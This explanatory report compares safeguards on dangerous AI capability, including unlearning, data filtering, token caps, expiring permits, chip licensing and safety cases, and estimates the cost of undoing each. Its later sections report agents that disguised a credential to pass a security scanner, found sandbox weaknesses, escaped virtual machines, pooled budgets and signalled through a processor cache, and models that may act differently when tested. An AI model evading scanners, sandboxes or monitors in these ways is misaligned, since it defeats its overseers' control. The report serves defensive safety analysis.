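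The attack is still small in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, because the documents and their accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

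Rosati and colleagues later tested one of the same filtered models and found it much less resistant. At the largest learning rate they tried, meaning the largest steps, it scored above 60 per cent after about 126 steps, but at a third of that rate it had reached only 48 per cent after 510. The two studies also measured knowledge differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard version of the biology test, so they removed questions that models could guess. Some of the fast recovery that Rosati and colleagues saw may therefore be better guessing. Even so, the 10,000 steps are best read as the result of one attack, since a stronger one might have succeeded sooner.

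Filtering can also work on single words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. They hid the medical tokens in each document and kept the rest. Whole-document filters miss fragments, which models can learn from. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English pages that quoted it.

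With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

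Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead let the model learn the unwanted subject, biology, in a small part of the network that they could later delete. Text labelled as biology could change only that part, and they switched it off while training the model on other subjects. After training, they set its weights to zero. What the model learned from biology text that the labels had missed still tended to end up in the reserved part, so labelling errors did less harm than they did with filtering. The method needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

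All four groups found that keeping a subject out of training withstands more fine-tuning than suppressing it afterwards, but they disagree about how much more. The table compares how many steps or tokens of fine-tuning each approach withstood.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Method | How many times longer it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | More than 10 |
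| Rosati and colleagues | 6.9 billion (filtered), 8 billion (others) | Document filtering | 2 to 6 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Document filtering | 6.5 to 7 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Deleting a reserved part | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token filtering | 13 |

The ratios can also overstate the protection. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the unlearned model needed 13 million tokens to recover and the model with the deleted part needed 92 million. On a chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the first would take about one minute and the second about eight.

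These figures may not hold for stronger attacks or for other kinds of model. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing capabilities during training, cites evidence that tamper-resistant models can be substantially less durable under stronger fine-tuning than earlier work reported. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the results for language models carry over to models trained on biological data. It cites earlier work in which fine-tuning one such model, Evo 2, on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data improved some capabilities with both useful and harmful applications.

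Researchers are also unsure why filtered models resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information cannot be the whole explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* models, because the results can also depend on how the weights are arranged. Two models can give identical answers and still differ in how easily they learn. If part of the resistance comes from the arrangement, an attacker might remove that part without finding any dangerous documents.

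An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of the relevant scientific paper in the prompt, and the models answered well. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text, prevented this but failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. An agent with web search could find such papers itself, so for agents this weakness may matter more than fine-tuning. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the same papers gains less from the model's help, though a capable model could still explain and combine them.

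### Smaller models

A smaller model has fewer weights and usually gets less training, so it learns less about everything. Based on Rathi and Radford's results, a developer would have to cut computation about 7,000-fold to make a model as bad at medicine as the token-filtered one. If the developer reduced the model's size and training data by the same factor, each would shrink about 84-fold (roughly the square root of 7,000), leaving about 21 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion. The resulting model would also be bad at history, grammar and arithmetic.

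The advantage of a smaller model is that fine-tuning cannot easily restore the missing capability. Further training can make a small model better at one task, but getting the general ability of a large model requires training a large one, although more inference can make up some of the difference. If the developer sells a small model but keeps a powerful one on the same servers for its own staff, a thief can still steal the powerful one.

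Rauba and colleagues propose a way to make one model behave like a smaller one when needed. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers that transform one set of values into another. The researchers rewrite a matrix as a sum of r simpler pieces and let the operator choose how many to use:

W(g) = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece g, where g ≤ r

At the highest setting, the model performs normally. At a lower setting, it can use fewer computations, which the researchers call having less privilege. They train it to work at both high and low settings, so that its performance declines gradually as the setting drops.

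In a small model with 1 billion parameters, lower settings hurt performance on hard problems more than on easy ones. In a model half that size, the researchers could suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology, by lowering the settings in particular parts of the network, without a loss in the other subjects they measured. At low settings, simple programs that read the model's internal activity could no longer recover the answers, so the answers were not merely missing from the model's output.

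But the unused pieces stay in the weights file, and anyone who has the file can turn them on again. The method is therefore a throttle, although it works inside the model and can target a particular subject. According to the paper, clever prompts or fine-tuning may also recover the suppressed capabilities. An operator who deleted the unused pieces would have a smaller model but would lose the flexibility that makes the method attractive.

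### Making fine-tuning slower

A developer could also leave the skill in the weights and try to make fine-tuning impractical. Rosati and colleagues found a way to do this but proved that the method cannot stop a knowledgeable attacker.

Their defence works because training fails when its steps are too large, and the more sharply the model's error curves as the weights change, the smaller those steps must be. The defence multiplies the largest singular values in several layers, which measure how much a layer can stretch its input, then adds layers that shrink the result by the same amount. The model's answers hardly change, but its error now curves so sharply that ordinary steps wreck the model and smaller ones barely change it. With a large enough multiplier, fine-tuning failed at every learning rate the researchers tried.

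Their theorem concerns the cost of undoing this. Suppose a network has n layers and the largest singular value in any of them is M. An attacker can split each layer into k milder ones, which gives:

Largest singular value ≤ M^(1/k), after adding at most (k − 1) × n layers

If M is 1,000,000 and the network has 20 layers, adding 40 layers reduces M to 100. If the defender raises M to a trillion, the attacker needs to add 100 layers instead of 40 to bring it down to 100. The defender can therefore make M much larger, while the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

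The theorem assumes a network of successive layers and an attacker who can change all the weights. A companion theorem shows that changing the weight matrices is the only way to slow training without limit, if the input data are bounded and the functions between the layers do not amplify signals or their rates of change much. The researchers extend the result to common modern designs under further technical assumptions. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, because those attackers do not need to break the defence.

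In an experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, the attack required a model four times as large when the defence used a multiplier of 100,000, and ten times as large when it used 10 million. This would discourage an amateur with one graphics card, but not a state. The theorem limits only how much a defender can slow training. If the model never learned the material, an attacker still has to find it.

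### What it takes to undo each limit

The table compares these methods with throttles. An (e) marks an estimate, and the fine-tuning costs are for models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Where the limit is | What undoes it | Who could do it | Rough time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | Serving software | A higher cap | The operator, or anyone with the weights and enough chips | Minutes, almost free to change (e) |
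| Speed cap | Serving software or chip supply | A new setting or more chips | The operator, or anyone with the weights and enough chips | Minutes for a setting, hours to months for chips (e) |
| Permissions | Scaffold and human reviewers | New permissions, another scaffold or a way round them | The operator, anyone with the weights, possibly the agent | Minutes to weeks (e) |
| Least-privilege setting | Code that runs the model | The full setting | The operator, or anyone with the full weights | Minutes, almost free (e) |
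| Unlearning | Weights | Brief fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated text | Anyone with the weights, including an operator by accident | About 20 to 70 steps in one study; under an hour and $100 (e) |
| Data filtering | Weights | Fine-tuning on the missing material, or putting it in the prompt | Anyone with the weights and the material; for prompts, any user with the material | 126 to over 10,000 steps; $10 to several hundred dollars for chips, perhaps tens of thousands for data (e) |
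| Smaller model | Weights | Training or obtaining a larger model | A well-funded developer, or anyone if a suitable open model exists | Months and millions of dollars to train (e); hours to download (e) |

Fine-tuning a larger model costs more, but not prohibitively so. Mistral Large 4 uses about seven times as many parameters per token as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so training it on the same 300 million tokens would take about 240 chip-hours, or some $700. Holding the whole model in memory during training would add to this. If the developer filtered the training data, the cost of obtaining the missing documents matters more than the cost of the chips, though it may also be small if the documents are public.

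### What removal costs

A filter that catches nearly all dangerous text also catches a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* found 98 per cent of the hazardous biology, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The general tests showed no damage, but they might miss a loss that matters mainly to a vaccine researcher. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical text also made the model slightly worse at biology.

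Rathi and Radford found that a model can still be trained to recognise and refuse requests about a subject that token filtering kept it from learning. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did worse and began to refuse harmless requests too.

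Filtering also seems to suit some hazards better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

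Hacking is a particularly difficult case because a model that finds a software flaw can help someone exploit it or repair it. Removing the skill would hurt defenders as well as attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity as an unsolved problem and raises the question of whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless data.

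An experiment with Rust, a programming language, suggests that capabilities removed by filtering training data can return quickly. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers filtered nearly all Rust code out of its training data. Even so, 17.6 per cent of its Rust programs compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a form it can run. After the model was trained on another 500 million tokens of ordinary unfiltered text, the share rose to 37.4 per cent, close to the 41.1 per cent for a model trained without filtering. If Rust was as common in that text as in the rest of the collection, only about a million of those tokens were Rust.

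The filtered model also needed only 13 to 28 per cent as much Rust data as the unfiltered one to reach the same accuracy at the three points measured. It could already program, so it had less to learn. A developer who removed attack code from the training data of a strong programming model could expect a similar result, although Rust is only an analogy for hacking.

Filtering the training data has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a budget cap, which holds back long cyberattacks but probably does little to stop a short, dangerous answer from memory. A developer worried about both risks could filter biology out of the training data and also cap the number of tokens the model can use.

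If removal proves unnecessary, it is also harder to reverse than a throttle, because a developer that filtered out useful material has to train the model again. As a compromise for models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training on filtered data and giving trusted users access to a separate database of the sensitive material. The most sensitive knowledge would then be outside the weights, so a thief who copied only the weights would not get it.

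### When is absence inherently safer?

Removing a skill from the weights makes a model inherently safer if restoring the skill would take at least as much effort as the easiest other way to get the same help. In that case, the weights give an attacker no advantage for that purpose. If restoring it would take much less effort, the hazard remains, and removal only makes the attacker work a little longer.

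Unlearning fails this test because restoring an unlearned skill costs roughly $100, less than training a capable model would. A small model passes if no amount of tools or extra inference would let it do the dangerous task, because an attacker would then need a different model.

If data filtering leaves out knowledge that exists only in documents an attacker cannot get, the filtered model is inherently safer with respect to that knowledge, even if somebody steals the model. If the attacker can find the documents with a web search, filtering mainly adds a delay. If another developer has published an equally capable free model that learned the material, an attacker will use that one. Releasing the filtered model still adds no danger in that case, but filtering it hardly makes the public safer.

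The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Even unlearning may hold against many customers who can only send prompts, because they cannot fine-tune the weights. It offers very little protection against someone who has stolen the weights and can fine-tune them.

A developer can't remove general skills such as planning and programming by leaving a short list of documents out of the training data. It can either train a weaker model and lose the useful work along with the harmful, or keep the skills in the weights and rely on safeguards.

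## Does the lesson of refrigerated storage carry over to AI?

A developer that leaves dangerous skills in a model's weights and relies on throttles is in much the same position as a company that keeps peroxides in a cold warehouse. In both cases the hazard remains, and the protection lasts only while a separate safeguard keeps working, such as a compressor, a token counter or an attentive reviewer.

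### Three ways to lose the cold

Cooling can end because the operator switches it off, an outside event stops it, or the material produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. These causes correspond fairly well to the three routes to restoration.

| How the protection ends | Chemical store | Throttled model |
|---|---|---|
| The operator removes it | Staff at Bhopal took the tank's refrigeration out of service | A developer raises a token cap or grants new permissions |
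| Something outside removes it | A flood cut off the cooling at Crosby | A thief copies the weights and runs them elsewhere |
| The contents defeat it | A peroxide heats itself until it burns | An agent obtains computing power or access that its operator withheld |

The analogy is this report's own, not a finding by chemical engineers or AI researchers. It is weakest in comparing a flood to a thief. Engineers can estimate flood risk from past floods, and at Crosby they had the records they needed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*, the nearest water gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994, not counting Hurricane Harvey. A thief looks for the weakest point and chooses when to act, so past attempts are a poor guide to the next one.

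Which chemical a model resembles depends on how the model is used. A model that only answers questions is like chilled ammonia, because in both cases nothing inside the system works against the limit. An agent with tools and a hard task is more like a peroxide, because getting around the limit may help it complete the task.

Throttling, like refrigeration, also reduces harm in everyday operation. Cold ammonia leaks more slowly than ammonia under pressure, and a throttled agent does less harm per mistake. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions at the start, and each action uses about 1,000 tokens. It can take at most about 20 wrong actions under a 20,000-token cap, compared with about 5,000 under a 5-million-token cap. While the cap holds, it limits the harm even if nobody notices the mistake, although the benefit is small if a single command can do all the damage.

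### Where the comparison breaks down

Refrigeration's worst weakness is that a chemical plant's cold store warms up when the power fails. A throttle can avoid this weakness if the model and the limit fail together, as they do when a data centre loses power and the model stops. If the token counter crashes while the chips keep running, the serving software may refuse every request or let every request through without a limit, depending on how engineers wrote it.

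Cutting the power is also difficult. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that AI systems run in many data centres around the world, with backup systems that save their work in an outage. Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the actions it has already started. In Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the example is an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. The article also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between agents and the servers that run their models.

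The timing is different too. Arkema's staff expected the peroxide to take a few days to reach a dangerous temperature, which left time to evacuate. An AI's cap can be lifted in seconds, and any delay comes afterwards, while the restored agent does its work. Processing 100 million tokens might take it a day or two on a single server. But the operator can also put the cap back in seconds, whereas a peroxide that has begun to run away is very hard to cool down.

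A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. Kletz's favourite remedy was to keep less of the hazardous material, and a company that halves its stock of peroxide roughly halves the largest possible fire. A developer that deletes half its copies of a model has fewer places to guard, but each remaining copy is as capable as before. The nearest equivalent of a smaller stock is a less capable model. A thief can also run a stolen model repeatedly, whereas peroxide burns only once. No throttle helps against that, so the developer needs separate defences against theft, such as limits on outgoing data.

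Finally, unlike refrigerated chemicals, AI systems can plan. OpenAI reports that its long-running model tried to use an access credential that a security scanner was set to block. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. The same model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had stopped before finding one, so a test with one of them would have made the sandbox look adequate.

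This makes agents much harder to test than peroxides. A peroxide in a given package decomposes at the same rate in a laboratory as in a warehouse at the same temperature, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether this is happening.

### A shortage of chips and a cap on plentiful chips

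Suppose a company owns one server with eight processors, which together can write at most 650 tokens a second with a model like Mistral Large 4. Whatever its settings, it cannot write more in a day than:

650 × 86,400 ≈ 56 million tokens

A larger company has a thousand such servers and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. Its servers could generate 56 billion tokens a day, and an engineer could raise the cap to 100 million within hours. The cap is an active safeguard, unlike the small company's limit, which is close to a passive one.

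A shortage limits the rate of work, however, and not the total. If the chips can write r tokens a second, then after t seconds:

Tokens written ≤ r × t

In two days, even the small company could generate more than 100 million tokens. A shortage can give people time to interrupt a long attack, but it won't stop a patient attacker. This protection also weakens as chips improve and better scaffolds accomplish more with each token.

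A general shortage would not hold back one dangerous model that the large company chose to prioritize. The company could restrict that model by keeping its weights on a single server with no connection to the others. Somebody would then have to move hardware or copy the weights to another machine to lift the limit. Both take longer than editing a setting, and colleagues are more likely to notice.

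Governments could also create a chip shortage deliberately. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They argue that governments could enforce this because the supply chain depends on so few companies. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Training a model well beyond today's best would also take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be difficult to hide.

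The plan would still allow factories to make chips for fast inference on approved models. This would hold back new capability but make existing models easier to run with large compute budgets, so it could ease the shortage that restrains them. Some of these chips would have one model's weights built into the circuit. Someone who stole a different model could not run it on such a chip, but the chip's owner could run the built-in model indefinitely. The professors accept that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips and strict monitoring of the factories.

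### What a dependable limit would need

A dependable limit should stop the model whenever the limit fails. One way to do this is to give the servers permits that expire. If each permit lasts T seconds and the permit system breaks down, a model that writes r tokens a second can write at most r × T more tokens before it stops. With five-minute permits and 650 tokens a second, that is 195,000 tokens.

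Every fault in the permit system interrupts paying customers, so an operator may prefer software that keeps the model running when a fault occurs. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a reason to resist this. It draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who taught that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a token counter that breaks once a week and stops the model may be a nuisance, but it is safer than one that breaks once a year and leaves the model unlimited.

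OpenAI moved towards stopping by default during 2026. In August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent taking ten actions a minute could take 600 actions before anyone had to pause it. The guidelines that OpenAI published in September make the pause automatic if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This helps when a reviewer is absent or overloaded, but not when a reviewer acknowledges the alert and misjudges it.

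The alarm also has to work independently of the limit, unlike the one at Bhopal, which staff disconnected along with the refrigeration. Dobbe writes that whoever controls a system must be able to determine its actual state, which Arkema could not do from the air temperature in its trailers. For a token cap, an operator could compare the software's count with a separate measurement of chip usage. A thousand jobs capped at 2.5 million tokens each can use at most 2.5 billion, so if they appear to have used 4 billion, something has bypassed the cap. The total would not reveal agents that pooled their budgets, as OpenAI's did in July, so the operator would also have to monitor agents' messages. The September guidelines recommend storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, which would help investigators if an agent or an employee tried to hide what had happened.

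No single person should be able to lift the limit. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model could pause a job, but the user could review the alert and let the job continue. This helps when the alert is false, but the user is also the person who most wants the job finished. Under the September guidelines, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a training run. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. But vetoes don't stop an engineer who can edit the cap without asking for permission, so the servers should block any such change until a second person confirms it.

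Lifting the limit should take time as well as agreement. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Negotiators wanted to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the agreement, so that other countries could respond. The post argues that the agreement collapsed for reasons that had little to do with this design. By the same measure, a token cap has a breakout time of minutes. An operator could lengthen it by delaying every increase by three days while evaluators test the model at the new budget. Reductions should take effect immediately, since a delay in tightening a limit could cause harm.

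The last requirement is that no single event should defeat every layer of protection. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the team that analysed hazards at Arkema's cold warehouses recorded no flood risk. It also found that none of the safeguards against power failure met company or industry standards for independent protection in a flood as severe as Harvey's. The AI equivalent of the flood could be one stolen administrator password that gives access to the token counter, the approval system and the monitor.

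OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. OpenAI also uses its own models to attack these defences to find gaps. In one such exercise, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents escaped from virtual machines, which are software copies of computers meant to isolate them. Agents also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring. The cache is an example of a hidden common cause, because two agents that appear separate in software may still share a processor.

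### Limits built into chips

A limit built into the chip would be harder for an operator to lift than one in the serving software. In a 2024 study separate from its work on weight theft, RAND proposed combining two older techniques, remote attestation (which lets outsiders check what software a chip is running) and tamper detection. Later that year, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to fund research on such mechanisms. It also suggested exempting chips that had them from new export restrictions, to give manufacturers a commercial reason to adopt them.

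In offline licensing, a chip generates a random number, and a regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key and then works until the licence expires. Without a new licence, it stops, so a failure in the licensing system leaves the chip off instead of unrestricted. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding this to existing chips by updating their firmware, the chips' built-in software. It estimated that some chips could support licensing within a year if they already had certain common security features.

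Firmware is still software, and an attacker may find a way to replace it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would instead put many licence checks into each chip's circuits and wire the public key in permanently. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old licence. The paper imagines a million chips, each with a thousand checking blocks that receive two licences a day for five years:

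1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^12 licences

With 2^128 possible random numbers, the chance that a new one matches one from any earlier licence is about 10^−26. The paper gives 10^−25, but both figures are negligible. A leaked signing key is a much more realistic danger. Whoever had it could license every chip with the matching public key, and nobody could replace that key because it is wired into the circuit.

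*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) also proposes adding more flexible controls to AI chips to support international agreements. The related *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that tampering with the check permanently disable the device and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The second requirement allows decision-makers to correct rules that turn out to be wrong, but it also allows them to remove the limit. Such a chip would shift the power to lift a throttle from the operator to whoever sets the rules.

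*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes other possible uses, such as confirming where a chip is and protecting weights from unauthorised access. These could make it harder to steal a model or run it on diverted chips. Licences based on the amount of computing would help less, because a harmful task may need only one server for a day or two. A regulator watching for huge training runs would probably ignore it.

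Much of this remains at the design stage. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* examines the related problem of checking that servers are running models and not secretly training them. Its author would want proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or checks that leave less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data available for hidden messages, but knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. The check against weight theft that Rinberg and colleagues tested left up to 0.5 per cent of the data available, about 50 times the 0.01 per cent limit if the two figures measure the same thing.

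### Safety cases

Hardware can enforce a limit, but someone still has to show that the limit is enough. Companies in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Under its guidelines, a second team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If a problem such as a newly discovered security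 flaw could invalidate the argument, OpenAI has to activate a plan to pause every affected run.

Engadget reported that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, although two months later Webtekno still described the end of the pause as unclear. By then OpenAI had cut off training from the live internet, so it had changed its practices as well as its written guidelines. But three days is a short time to write and challenge a rigorous safety case, unless most of the work was already complete. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

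Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting such attempts would be especially useful for throttles, because an agent's failed attempt to exceed its cap is a warning that comes with little harm.

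A more basic gap for throttled models is that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so an operator could raise a finished model's token cap without triggering them. A safety case for the throttle would state the cap, the best scaffold evaluators had tried, and the tasks the model still failed. Changing the cap or the scaffold would call for a new argument.

OpenAI's latest proposal for common limits could miss the same change. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. To measure capability, it favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, in which the model gave each actual token a probability pᵢ, it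 is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. The formula doesn't include token budgets, tools or permissions, so a model's perplexity stays the same when its operator lifts a throttle. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The other tests would therefore have to detect latent capability.
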